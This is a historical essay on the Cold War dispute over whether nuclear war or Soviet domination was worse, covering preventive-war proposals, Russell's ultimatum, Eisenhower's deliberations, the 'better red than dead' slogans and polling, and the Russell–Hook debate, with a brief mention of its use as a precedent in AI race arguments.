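# Nuclear War or Soviet Domination: The Cold War Debate and Its Use as a Precedent for AI

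## The choice between nuclear war and Soviet rule

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, along with their allies, from the late 1940s until the Soviet collapse in 1991. In the 1950s and early 1960s, people in the West argued openly about whether nuclear war was worse than Soviet domination, meaning rule by the Soviet Union or lasting subordination to it. Some would accept a larger risk of war to keep Soviet power out of Western Europe, while others would accept a larger risk of Soviet rule to make war less likely. Many denied that anyone had to choose.

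Writers on artificial intelligence have recently returned to this argument, some citing its slogans, because the United States and China are competing to build the most capable systems. They ask how much risk of an AI catastrophe is worth taking to stop China from building them first, just as Cold War writers asked how much risk of nuclear war was worth taking to prevent Soviet rule.

### The weapons

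The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month. No other country had one for the next four years. A war in that period could have wrecked Soviet cities and left much of Europe under Red Army occupation, but Soviet forces had no means of destroying an American city.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than many American officials had expected. In November 1952 the United States set off its first hydrogen device, with a yield of about ten million tons of TNT, several hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that drew part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. According to the history magazine American Heritage, Americans knew by 1961 that a five-megaton bomb on Times Square would destroy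 virtually everything within two miles, and that several miles out the main danger to life would be radioactive fallout.

Bombers still needed hours to reach their targets, but in August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile of intercontinental range, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In *Has Man a Future?*, the British philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner Bertrand Russell (1961) thought that Britain might get four minutes' notice of an attack and hoped that America might get twenty-five. He also reprinted a declaration that scientists from both blocs had adopted in Vienna in September 1958, with only one American abstaining. The scientists expected a full-scale war to destroy most centres of civilisation in the countries that fought it, and fallout to kill many millions of people, including some in countries that had stayed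 out.

Russell's own views on policy changed between 1948 and 1959. A US Senate subcommittee pointed this out, adding that he had been seventy-six in 1948 and was eighty-seven in 1959. Russell replied that the weapons had changed too. In 1948 only America had the atomic bomb, but by 1959 both America and the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb. He thought that before both had it, one side might have won a nuclear war and imposed its will on the world, but he saw no such possibility afterwards.

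The dates also help to separate two kinds of attack that people often confuse. A country starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to be more dangerous in later years. The argument for one was strongest while the American monopoly lasted, or while the Soviet arsenal was still small. A country launches a pre-emptive strike because it believes the enemy will attack within minutes or hours. Missiles made this the more pressing worry, since whoever fired first could hope to destroy much of the other side's force on the ground. The belief that an attack was coming could also be mistaken. Russell feared that each side's warning system would one day report an attack that was not happening, and that the "counter-attack" would look to the other side like plain aggression.

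According to Gallup, 67% of Americans in 1951 thought that the United States should drop an atomic bomb first in an all-out war with Russia, while 20% would use it only in reply. Gallup calls this openness to a pre-emptive strike. But the question assumed that the war was already under way, so the answers show little about whether Americans supported starting one.

### What people meant by Soviet domination

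Western ideas of Soviet rule came largely from the Soviet Union under Joseph Stalin, who held power from the late 1920s until his death in 1953, and from Eastern Europe after 1945. Stalin's government forced peasants onto collective farms, which led to a famine that killed millions. It also shot hundreds of thousands of people in the purge of 1937–38 and ran a huge system of labour camps. At the Yalta conference in 1945, Stalin had agreed to allow democratic governments in Eastern Europe. Instead, as Russell put it, he established a "rigid military and police dictatorship" in every satellite country. Both sides of the debate, including fierce critics of Western nuclear policy such as Russell, mostly agreed that Stalin's rule had been bad.

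West Germans had an example of Soviet rule next door, in East Germany. In 1956 the political-education periodical *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (APuZ, 1956) printed extracts from a confidential record of discussions among senior East German party officials. Its editors described a system that lacked mass support and had to use terror permanently, for fear of another workers' rising like the one Soviet tanks put down on 17 June 1953. They likened conditions on the collective farms to serfdom. APuZ was a West German state publication writing about a rival state, so its descriptions should be read with caution, but the rising did happen. Two years later, *Der V. SED-Parteitag und die Vollendung der Sowjetisierung Mitteldeutschlands* (1958), in the same periodical, described how East Germany had been Sovietised in stages. By the communists' own account, an "anti-fascist democratic order" lasted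 until about 1952, six years of laying the foundations of socialism followed, and a third stage would now complete the process. A reader could conclude that subordination need not begin with anything that looked like conquest.

Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary in November 1956, and in June 1958 the government they had installed executed the revolution's leader, Imre Nagy.

People who spoke of Soviet "domination" could mean anything from rule over one country to rule over the whole world, and they did not always say which. Hayhurst, who has studied Russell's early post-war views, reports that in the spring of 1948 Russell thought a Red Army conquest of Western Europe was a strong possibility. In the summer of 1954 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed a survey of 6,500 Americans. According to The Harvard Crimson, the respondents were slightly pessimistic about the long-run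 chances of keeping the communists from taking the rest of Europe and Asia without a world war. This was the popular form of the dilemma, although only one percent of respondents listed communists or lost civil liberties among their general worries.

In surveys from 1978 to 1981 collected in Smith's *The Polls*, between 55% and 73% of Americans still said that Russia sought global domination. Respondents disagreed about whether it would risk a major war to achieve this, with between 18% and 39% of the whole sample saying it would. The answer mattered for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. If Soviet leaders wanted domination but would not fight a major war for it, deterrence could hold them back at a fairly low risk of war. If they would fight, the same threats were far more dangerous to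 make.

### The slogans

The slogan "better Red than dead," which came to stand for the whole dispute, first appears in a report on a German regional election. In 1958 West Germany was deciding whether its forces should have tactical nuclear weapons. *Die Kampagne "Kampf dem Atomtod"* tells the history of the "fight atomic death" movement, which formed to protest against the plan. On 6 July, voters in North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, gave a narrow majority to Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's Christian Democrats (CDU), who supported the weapons. The next day an Ohio newspaper, the *Akron Beacon Journal*, reported that the Socialists had campaigned on lines "sometimes described as 'better Red than dead'" and that the Nagy executions had hurt them.

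This is the earliest political use recorded in *'better red than dead'*, an entry on the etymology website Word Histories, and the word "sometimes" shows that the phrase was already in circulation. The phrase reads more like a label given by outsiders than a motto the Socialists had chosen. The entry also includes a possible allusion from two days earlier, when the advice column "Dear Abby" used the rhyme as the headline for a letter about a parakeet with lipstick on its head, a joke that works better if readers already knew the original.

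Word Histories found "better dead than red" once in 1930, in a sarcastic comment about a factory owner who made his workers pray, and then not again until September 1959, when a woman at a rally in Chicago used it against the visiting Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Many people credit a German version, *lieber tot als rot*, to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. According to the Oxford English Dictionary, which Word Histories cites, there is no evidence that the German is older than the English. In July 1958, a speaker at a congress of East Germany's ruling party, the SED (1958), called the German phrase the CDU's election slogan in North Rhine-Westphalia and repeated a story that someone had invented it in the bishop's palace at Essen. He was hostile to the CDU, so his account of its slogan may be unreliable, but his speech shows that the German phrase was in use more than a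 year before the Chicago rally.

People often credit Russell with "better red than dead", but he rejected the attribution. In *Has Man a Future?* he attributed the slogan to "West German friends of peace", which fits the evidence from 1958. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 30611* (2014), an entry in the catalogue of his papers, summarises a letter of 20 December 1961 in which he blamed the American columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop for attaching the phrase to him in a 1955 article. The archivist suspects that he had the year wrong, and the first known printing of the phrase dates from 1958. The confusion is understandable because Russell did argue in 1958 that communist domination would be a lesser evil than human extinction if those were the only alternatives.

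Russell wrote that neither that slogan nor its opposite fairly presented the problem that East and West had to face, and he guessed that some Russians might have their own version, "Better capitalists than corpses". The East German speaker had likewise said of the CDU's slogan that the question did not arise in that form. President John F. Kennedy agreed, though as a candidate in September 1960 he had himself asked whether the world would move towards freedom or slavery, or be destroyed (Kennedy, 1960, *Speech of Senator John F. Kennedy, Sheraton Park Hotel, Washington, DC*). In November 1961, in *Address at University of Washington*, Kennedy (1961) attacked extremists on both sides who saw only two choices, such as "suicide or surrender", and who believed that Americans had "to be either Red or dead". *Kennedy Revisited -2* (2008) reprints the passage.

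### What the public said

In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Gallup's British organisation asked people, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time, which called the question "loaded", reported that 31% chose red, 21% preferred nuclear war and 48% refused to answer. In the same report, only one person in eight thought Berlin worth a nuclear war, 81% put their faith in a summit meeting, and 3% thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war.

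In a comparable American poll, taken on 19–24 October 1961, Gallup asked people to suppose they had to decide between fighting an all-out nuclear war and living under communist rule. According to White's *Seeing Red*, a study of American opinion in the Cold War, 80% would fight, 6% would live under communist rule and 14% had no opinion. Among those who gave an answer, about 60% of the British and about 7% of the Americans chose communist rule.

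Some of that gap must come from the wording. The British question was a rhyme about being alive, while the American one asked respondents to make the decision and described war as something one fights, which invites a patriotic reply. Americans also detested communism so much that few would have seen it as the lesser evil. White reports that the share giving communism the lowest possible mark, on a scale from plus five to minus five, rose from 78% in 1951 to 94% in 1954. Optimism about surviving is a less likely explanation. Several months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Gallup found that only 5% of Americans rated their chances of living through a nuclear war as "very good", though the British were asked a slightly different question.

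The British respondents who refused to choose may have been the most sensible in either poll. Both questions asked people to choose between two certain disasters, and no government could offer that choice.

### From the slogan to the odds

Governments could shift the odds of war and of Soviet domination. Supporters of the West German decision on tactical weapons could say that a better-armed Germany was harder to attack or bully, while opponents could say that the weapons made Germany a target and a misunderstanding more likely. Both could be right, in which case the policy would lower the chance of domination and raise the chance of war. Kennedy thought a country could provoke belligerence if it was willing to resist force but not to talk, and could invite disaster if it was willing to talk but not to resist. The main Western policy, containment, was to block Soviet expansion without war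 and wait for the Soviet system to change, which depended on both risks staying low for long enough.

A nuclear war could also lead to foreign domination. Russell thought it just possible, though improbable, that a neutral country would come through the war intact and rule the remnants of the great powers despotically. This might be China if the wind blew from the east, or an alliance of South Africa and Australia if it blew from the west.

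If a policy changes both risks at once, it is no longer enough to know which outcome is worse. One has to know how much worse. The break-even ratio is the number of times worse than domination a catastrophe must be before the policy that risks it stops being worthwhile. Suppose that policy A, a firm nuclear deterrent, carries a 10% risk of war and a 2% risk of domination over some period, and that policy B, giving the weapons up, carries a 2% risk of war and a 40% risk of domination. The figures are invented. Count domination as a loss of 1 and war as a loss of *r*, and count any future that avoids both as no loss. The expected losses are then:

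- Policy A: 0.10*r* + 0.02
- Policy B: 0.02*r* + 0.40

A has the lower expected loss when 0.10*r* + 0.02 is less than 0.02*r* + 0.40, or when *r* is below 4.75. In general, the break-even ratio is the domination risk that A removes divided by the war risk that A adds, which here is 0.38/0.08. Someone who thinks war is three times as bad as domination gets an expected loss of 0.32 from A and 0.46 from B, and should keep the deterrent. If they think war is ten times as bad, the losses are 1.02 and 0.60, and they should give up the weapons.

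The slogans are an extreme case of this scheme, in which A makes war certain and B makes domination certain. The ratio is then exactly 1, so asking "red or dead?" shows only whether a person puts *r* above or below 1. Someone who thought war three times as bad as domination would have told Gallup "red" but, on these numbers, would still have been right to support the deterrent. The British 31% therefore cannot be read as a vote for disarmament.

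The ratio is also very sensitive to the probabilities, which nobody could measure. If B's risk of domination is 10% rather than 40%, the ratio falls from 4.75 to 1. If B's risk stays at 40% but A's risk of war is 3% rather than 10%, the ratio rises to 38. So two people could agree on exactly how bad war and Soviet rule would be and still support opposite policies, because one thought deterrence was safer than the other did.

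The risk of war also depends on the length of the period considered. Russell argued that a mistaken attack was not very likely on any given day but would become almost certain over time unless policies changed. He quoted the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most. If Snow was right, and if the explosions led to general war, then policy A carried a risk of war close to 100% over a decade. Compared with the same policy B, the break-even ratio drops to about 0.4, so the deterrent is worth keeping only for someone who thinks Soviet rule is more than twice as bad as nuclear war.

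## Proposals for preventive war against the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

In the late 1940s some Americans, and for a while Bertrand Russell, expected war with the Soviet Union and concluded that the West should force a confrontation while it alone had the bomb. By 1961 Russell made a similar forecast, that nuclear war would almost certainly come unless policies changed, but he wanted both sides to give up the weapons.

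### The closing-window argument

Advocates of preventive war argued that war with the Soviet Union was bound to come, that the Soviet Union was growing stronger every year, and that an early war would be less destructive than a late one. They concluded that the West should strike immediately. This is a closing-window argument, because the chance to win with less destruction disappears as the rival arms.

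A leader can accept this reasoning without being eager for war. In *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house think tank, a University of Maryland scholar points out that cautious leaders attend to worst cases. They may come to see a rival's rearmament, or even its population growth, as an attack already under way, so that a preventive war feels like a pre-emptive strike with a longer timetable.

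A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on its first premise. Let *E* be the harm of an early war, *L* the harm of a late one, and *p* the chance that the late war happens if nobody strikes. Striking causes harm *E* for certain, while waiting causes harm *pL* on average, so striking is better only if *p* is greater than *E*/*L*. If an early war would do a quarter of the harm of a late one, *p* has to be above 25%. If war is certain, *p* is 1, and striking is better even if the early war would be only slightly less harmful.

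This condition leaves out the possibility that waiting might end in Soviet domination without a war, which strengthens the case for striking. It also assumes that an early war would prevent a later one. If an early war leaves a chance *s* of another, larger war later, the condition becomes *p* − *s* > *E*/*L*, which is harder to meet. With *p* at 40% and *E*/*L* at a quarter, the early war is worth fighting only if it reduces the chance of a later one to below 15%.

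The most famous version of the argument is a remark attributed to John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and advised the US government on nuclear weapons. He reportedly said that if you proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if you proposed five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock. The source is an obituary by the journalist Clay Blair in Life magazine of 25 February 1957, which dates the remark to 1950. Von Neumann had died earlier that month, so he could not confirm or correct it. Blair also quotes him as saying that with the Russians it was "not a question of whether but of when", which is the first premise of the argument. Combined with the belief that war would do more harm the longer it was delayed, this premise implies attacking as soon as possible.

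### Russell's ultimatum

In October 1945, Russell wrote in the British magazine *Cavalcade* that he preferred all the chaos of atomic war to world domination by a government as evil as the Nazis, according to *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984). At that time, he did not expect an atomic war to end human life.

In the article, Russell proposed a confederation of nations strong enough to stop any war. He argued that if the Soviet Union refused to join after being given time to reflect, war against it would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". Yet in a private letter of 1 September, he had said that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, and that he would not dream of advocating it. The letter appears in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994), which goes through Russell's statements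 one by one.

Russell later linked the threat to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. In *Russell's Anti-Communist Rhetoric Before and After Stalin's Death*, Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 when Russell urged this kind of pressure. In a typical speech, to the Royal Empire Society on 3 December 1947, he imagined a Western alliance inviting Russia to join on the alliance's terms and going to war if it refused. He was inclined to think Russia would give way. If it did not, and the West acted soon, he thought the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government.

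In 1948 the communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and Russell grew less hopeful. In March he still recommended the threat but gave no opinion on whether it would work. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American professor, that communism "must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, though he hoped he was wrong. That November, with Berlin under Soviet blockade, he spoke at Westminster School in London. Someone asked about Britain's chances in another war, and he replied that unless Soviet policy changed, the possibilities were war before the Russians had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said that the choice between the other two was clear to him. Newspapers reported this as a call for immediate war, but he denied that it was.

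Scholars still disagree about how to describe Russell's position. Perkins distinguishes between urging war outright, threatening war while expecting the Soviets to give in, and threatening war while expecting them not to. He finds no case in which Russell urged war outright. Russell expected the threat to work in his public statements of 1945 to 1947, and recommended it while expecting it to fail only in the letter to Marseille. Blitz largely agrees in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, describing Russell as a pacifist who allowed exceptions and who proposed threatening war in order to prevent one. Lackey thinks there is almost no difference between threatening war and urging it in this case, because the ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty. Perkins answers that it would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have remained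 socialist.

Perkins is right that Russell attached conditions, and critics who said he simply wanted to drop bombs on Moscow were unfair. But a conditional threat still risks war, and if Russell thought there was an 80% chance that the Soviets would yield, he was proposing a 20% chance of atomic war within a year or two. He knew this, and told the BBC in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". He also seems to have been less optimistic in private than in public. On 24 November 1947, nine days before the Royal Empire Society speech, he wrote to Albert Einstein that frightening Russia was the only hope of peace, and a slender one.

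Russell's later accounts conflict. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive atomic war a communist invention. In 1956, Hayhurst reports, he called his proposal "the worst thing" he had ever said, and in the 1959 interview he said the story was entirely true and he did not repent of it. Perkins suspects that Russell had widened his definition of preventive war after Marseille published the letter in 1954, partly to draw attention away from its contents. By then Russell was becoming a leader of the campaign against nuclear weapons.

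### Officers and a Navy Secretary

Some American officers reached conclusions similar to Russell's from the theory of air power. As Gentile (2000) explains in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, they reasoned that enough enemy bombers would always get through to do terrible damage, so the only real defence was to destroy them and the industry behind them before the bombers took off.

General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official report on the air campaign against Japan, wrote in 1947 that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it builds a force meant for America's eventual destruction. On this view, destroying that force first was defence. The definition makes the first premise true automatically, because if arming is already war, nobody has to show that an attack will follow. Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a largely nuclear preventive war in a secret memorandum of April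 1948. The same year, Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wrote in the Air Force's professional journal that the public needed to be informed about atomic dangers so that it would give its leaders the power to act first.

The idea reached President Harry Truman through a report on the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. The evaluation board, led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in December 1947 that America had to rethink what counted as aggression and be ready to attack before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed these paragraphs so that Truman would consider them carefully, and told him that the decision was political. Defense Secretary James Forrestal explained in a covering letter that the passages concerned a law obliging the president, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic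 "retaliation" before an enemy atomic attack, in order to prevent it.

Gentile calls all of this preventive war, but he uses the term for any strike on an enemy that seems to threaten an air attack. The board mainly feared a surprise attack, and much of what it wanted was therefore permission to strike pre-emptively. General Curtis LeMay, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1948, distinguished pre-emption from preventive war and favoured only pre-emption. Ofstie and Anderson were ready to go further than pre-emption.

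In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The speech publicly embarrassed the government, and within two days the State Department announced that Matthews had not been speaking for it. He remained Navy Secretary until 1951, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

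Anderson, by then head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in a newspaper interview days after Matthews spoke, and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, relieved him of his command. Bernard Brodie, soon to be a leading nuclear strategist, wrote to him on 2 September that Anderson's dismissal had brought his view to the nation more forcefully than anything else could have. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace", and that many in the military had favoured preventive war.

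### What an early war would have cost

Russell assumed that a war fought during the American atomic monopoly would be short. Asked at Westminster School how he knew, he said that people in a position to know had told him atomic bombs would quickly finish the Russian war effort.

Advocates of preventive war overestimated American atomic strength. By Lackey's figures, the United States had only two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. The government kept these figures so secret that Russell could hardly have known them. The bombs would also have been hard to deliver. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of Strategic Air Command's bombers failed to get off the ground, and in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one completed its mission as planned.

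In the Harmon Report of May 1949, as Gentile summarises it, a military committee estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. The committee concluded that the attack would not break the population's will, and might unite people behind their government. It also would not stop the Red Army from moving west. Lackey thinks a preventive war in 1948 would have massacred Russian civilians and then put all of continental Western Europe under Soviet occupation. In that case the West would have had both a nuclear war and the Soviet domination that the war was meant to prevent.

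American officials gave much the same answer in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy review that a group from the State and Defense Departments completed in April 1950. It set out four courses: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength. Supporters of war argued that the Soviet Union was in effect already at war with the free world, and that democracies would not mobilise properly unless a war made them. *NSC 68* called the second argument powerful in the light of history, and said that the free world had to prove it wrong.

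NSC 68 opposed preventive war first on military grounds. An atomic attack would not make the Soviet leadership surrender, and Soviet armies could still overrun most or all of Eurasia. The long struggle that followed would destroy Western Europe's free institutions and cripple its ability to recover. Americans would probably rally behind the war, but responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", and many would doubt that the war was just. Even more people abroad would doubt it, especially in Western Europe after a Soviet occupation in which outspoken opponents had been killed. These doubts would make it hard to build a decent international order after the war, so a military victory would bring the West little closer to winning the ideological conflict with communism.

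NSC 68 also ruled out an ultimatum of Russell's kind, at least as things stood, because the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority as a threat to extract agreements. It did allow for pre-emption. If a Soviet attack was on its way, American forces should strike with full weight, if possible before the Soviet blow landed.

The drafters agreed with the advocates of war on the second premise. They expected the Soviet Union to be able to deliver a devastating surprise attack within four or five years, and named 1954 as the year of greatest danger. But they thought a Western build-up could push this date back, perhaps repeatedly, and leave time for the Soviet system to change. Growing Soviet strength made a strike urgent only if the West could not keep pace. For a while the United States did more than keep pace, and its stockpile passed a thousand weapons by 1953. It had held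 a nuclear monopoly in 1948 but lacked the means to win quickly. By 1953 it had lost the monopoly but gained those means, so the opportunity for preventive war had in one respect improved.

### Eisenhower's deliberations

The most practical objection in NSC 68 was therefore weakening when Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953. That year, a committee led by James Doolittle, a retired Air Force general, recommended that Washington give the Soviet Union a deadline to come to terms or face war. Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent* takes this episode from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet fusion test followed in August.

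On 8 September Eisenhower sent a memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He wrote that to deter an attack, the United States would have to be ready at all times to do more damage to the enemy than the enemy could hope to do in return. But if the contest went on indefinitely, its cost would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Americans would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war themselves at the "most propitious moment".

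Eisenhower's closing-window argument started from the worry that America could not afford to deter the Soviets forever and still remain a free country, rather than from a claim that they were bound to attack. He posed it as a question, under a condition he hoped to avoid, and his defence policy, the New Look, was largely an attempt to make deterrence cheap enough to last.

According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the Joint Chiefs' Advance Study Group went further in May 1954, proposing that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union soon, before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. Eisenhower may have helped create the group. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1951 that he had released three bright young officers in 1947 to form an "Advanced Study Group" on long-range security problems, and that the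 Joint Chiefs took over its work in 1949. It is uncertain whether this was the same group.

General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, condemned the proposal as contrary to the nation's founding principles. He later wrote in American Heritage that preventive war with nuclear weapons would take the country down "the road of international immorality past the point of no return".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff as a body did not adopt the proposal, but they shared some of the anxiety behind it. In *Negotiations with the Soviet Bloc* (June 1954), they warned that the present trend might soon jeopardize American security, and they expected any disarmament agreement with Moscow to seriously disadvantage the United States. If a rival is gaining and no treaty can stop it, the remaining options are to outbuild it, live with the danger or fight.

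Eisenhower rejected preventive war. In June 1954 he asked senior officers what anyone would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and starving, without government or communications. NSC 68 had made a similar point about the aftermath, and the point was stronger by 1954 because American weapons could do far more damage. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, reported this under the headline *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War* (1954).

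In autumn 1954, the National Security Council began reviewing basic policy and asked its members to propose changes by 18 November (National Security Council 1954). The resulting paper, NSC 5501 of January 1955, stated that the United States and its allies must reject both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war. By then the Soviet Union had a growing arsenal with which to retaliate against a first strike, and the European allies were still the most likely to suffer.

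Eisenhower rejected preventive war, but not because he thought war worse than Soviet rule. According to an article from History News Network, he privately told the British ambassador during his second term that he "would rather be atomized than communized", which, taken literally, makes war the lesser evil. He still had good reason not to start a war in 1954, because a strike would have made war certain, while waiting left a fair chance of avoiding both war and Soviet rule.

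Brodie later called preventive war a "live issue" before 1950, but only among "a very small but earnest minority". In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), named after the shrinking American nuclear lead, Marc Trachtenberg found that worry about the lead affected strategy from 1949 to 1954, and that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly common inside the government. *War for Peace*, by Buhite and Hamel (1990), follows the question through to 1955. Brodie's and Trachtenberg's accounts can both be accurate, because few people openly recommended a war but many more accepted most of the premises. Some who rejected the conclusion, including Eisenhower, had to think about why.

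### Was war bound to come?

Supporters of preventive war drew much of their confidence from the 1930s. Blitz shows that Russell compared Stalin to Hitler, whose demands had only grown when Britain and France tried to appease him. George Kennan, the diplomat who first set out the policy of containment, thought the comparison misleading. According to *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998), he believed that Soviet hostility was deep, but that there was no programme of military conquest like Hitler's and the main danger was political. A study written for the Office of Net Assessment cites this view as one reason preventive war never won over Washington, but gives more weight to American moral aversion to starting wars.

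The government's own estimates did not support the first premise either. Gentile reports that early post-war studies predicted that the Soviet Union would avoid a major war for several years, and that if one came it would be through miscalculation. NSC 162/2, the basic policy paper of October 1953 (reproduced in part by Alpha History), said that the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a general war deliberately in the near future, but might soon be able to deal American industry a crippling blow. These judgements were consistent, because a rival's growing ability to attack is not evidence that it has decided to. The two sides can also make war by miscalculation less likely by warning each other clearly, or by building forces that can survive a first strike and so need not be used in haste.

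Russell's three alternatives at Westminster School left out coexistence, though Perkins notes that Russell had not entirely overlooked it. In *Cavalcade* he had offered a second-best plan, in which America would protect countries that joined its alliance and made no bombs of their own, much as NATO later did. At Westminster he said the Soviet dictatorship was certain to fall eventually, and thought thirty years might be enough to re-educate Russia. These beliefs gave him a reason to wait. Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed starting one without the Soviet Union and letting it join later.

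Coexistence is roughly what happened, and many writers treat that as settling the question. *The Failure of Rollback and Preventive War* (2006), a book extract published by VPM, says that history has refuted the case for preventive war, because the Soviet Union was always weaker than it looked and collapsed on its own. An essay in American Affairs adds that each side's war plans assumed the other would start the war, and that no evidence shows either ever wanted to attack the other's homeland. This last claim is plainly false of Anderson, Ofstie and the Advance Study Group, though it may be true of the men who could have ordered an attack.

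The peaceful outcome counts heavily against people like von Neumann who thought war was certain. An observer who in 1950 thought a 90% chance of a major war and a 20% chance equally plausible should have favoured the lower estimate by eight to one by 1991, after four decades without one. But the same four decades barely help to decide between a 20% chance and a 40% chance, favouring the lower by only four to three. If an early war would have done a quarter of the harm of a late one and ended the danger for good, there was reason to strike if the chance of a late war was 40%, but not if it was 20%. The evidence on how few bombs there were in 1948 and how the Red Army would have responded is therefore a better argument against those who advocated war that year than the fact that no war came.

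Nobody tried Russell's ultimatum, so nobody knows whether Stalin would have given way. A preventive war would also have made it hard to know whether the war was necessary, because, as the Office of Net Assessment study notes, heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it existed. If Truman had attacked in 1950, the survivors would never have learned that the Soviet Union could collapse without a war, and many would probably have gone on believing that he had no choice.

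## Russell and Hook on surrender and survival, 1958–1962

In 1958, Russell and Sidney Hook argued in print about what the West should do if Moscow demanded submission under threat of nuclear attack, a question Eisenhower's case for waiting had not settled. Hook taught philosophy at New York University. He had been a Marxist in the early 1930s and was by now one of the best-known anti-communists on the American left. Both men took communist domination to mean communist rule over the whole world.

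### The exchange in The New Leader

American readers had already heard that Russell would accept such rule. In February 1958 Time reported that he and the writer Philip Toynbee thought nuclear disarmament would probably bring communist domination but preferred that to the prospect of nuclear war. In October the evangelical magazine Christianity Today (1958) quoted the report and placed such thinkers "to all practical purposes, on the side of Moscow's immorality". This was unfair to Russell. According to *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, his anti-communism softened only slowly, and he remained wary of campaigning for peace beside Western communists.

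His proposals at the time were also fairly moderate. Russell (1958), in *Bertrand Russell on Negotiations*, a letter to The New Republic, asked for an agreed end to nuclear tests and the abolition of hydrogen bombs, with neutral countries such as India and Sweden as inspectors. Conventional forces would shrink without changing the balance of power. East and West Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary would form a neutral zone without foreign troops. Britain might give up its hydrogen bombs if that helped stop other countries from getting them. None of this required the West to submit, but it did require Soviet agreement, and Hook wanted to know what Russell would do without it.

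Hook opened the exchange with "A Foreign Policy for Survival" in The New Leader, an anti-communist weekly. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 6733* (2004) dates the article to 7 April 1958 and lists it with a letter the magazine sent Russell three days later. Hook criticized the view that the West should disarm unilaterally if Moscow rejected controlled disarmament, even if communist rule followed.

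Russell replied on 26 May in "World Communism and Nuclear War". He argued that a nuclear war might end the human race, and that extinction would be permanent. Communist rule would be terrible, he wrote, but tyrannies pass and the people who survive them can rebuild. If the West had to choose between the two, communist rule was the lesser evil. Hook answered in the same issue with "A Free Man's Choice", which denied both that the West faced that choice and that survival came before everything else.

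The last round appeared in the issue of 7–14 July. The Russell Archives list Russell's article as "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's as "Bertrand Russell Retreats". Whether Russell had retreated depends on his original position. He certainly preferred communist rule to extinction, but he could do so without recommending either. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*, a profile from January 1962, points out that his 1959 book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* never advocates surrender to the Soviet Union.

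Hook restated his position in the winter of 1962, when the New York quarterly Partisan Review asked fifteen writers seven questions. The last was whether the issues in the Cold War were decisive enough to be worth a nuclear war. *The Cold War and the West* (Arendt, Hook and colleagues, 1962) contains their replies, written soon after the Berlin crisis. In his, Hook drew on his debates with Russell and added to them.

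### Would a world tyranny pass?

Russell's case for preferring communist rule to extinction depends heavily on how long that rule would last. Suppose that a communist world government would last two hundred years on average, and that humanity would otherwise have ten thousand years ahead of it. Even if life under that government were worth nothing, domination would take away only two hundred years of worthwhile life while extinction would take away ten thousand, making extinction fifty times as bad. If the government lasted as long as humanity, the two losses would be equal, and if life under it were also worse than no life, permanent domination would be the greater loss.

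The German philosopher Karl Jaspers took seriously the possibility that total rule would be permanent. His book *The Atom Bomb and the Future of Man*, also published in 1958, weighed the danger that the bomb could destroy human life against the danger that total rule could destroy the freedom that makes life worth living. He thought people might be right to risk even the existence of mankind to prevent total rule, though he offered no formula for deciding when. He hoped that a change in how people thought and behaved, in private life as well as in politics, would keep them from ever facing that decision.

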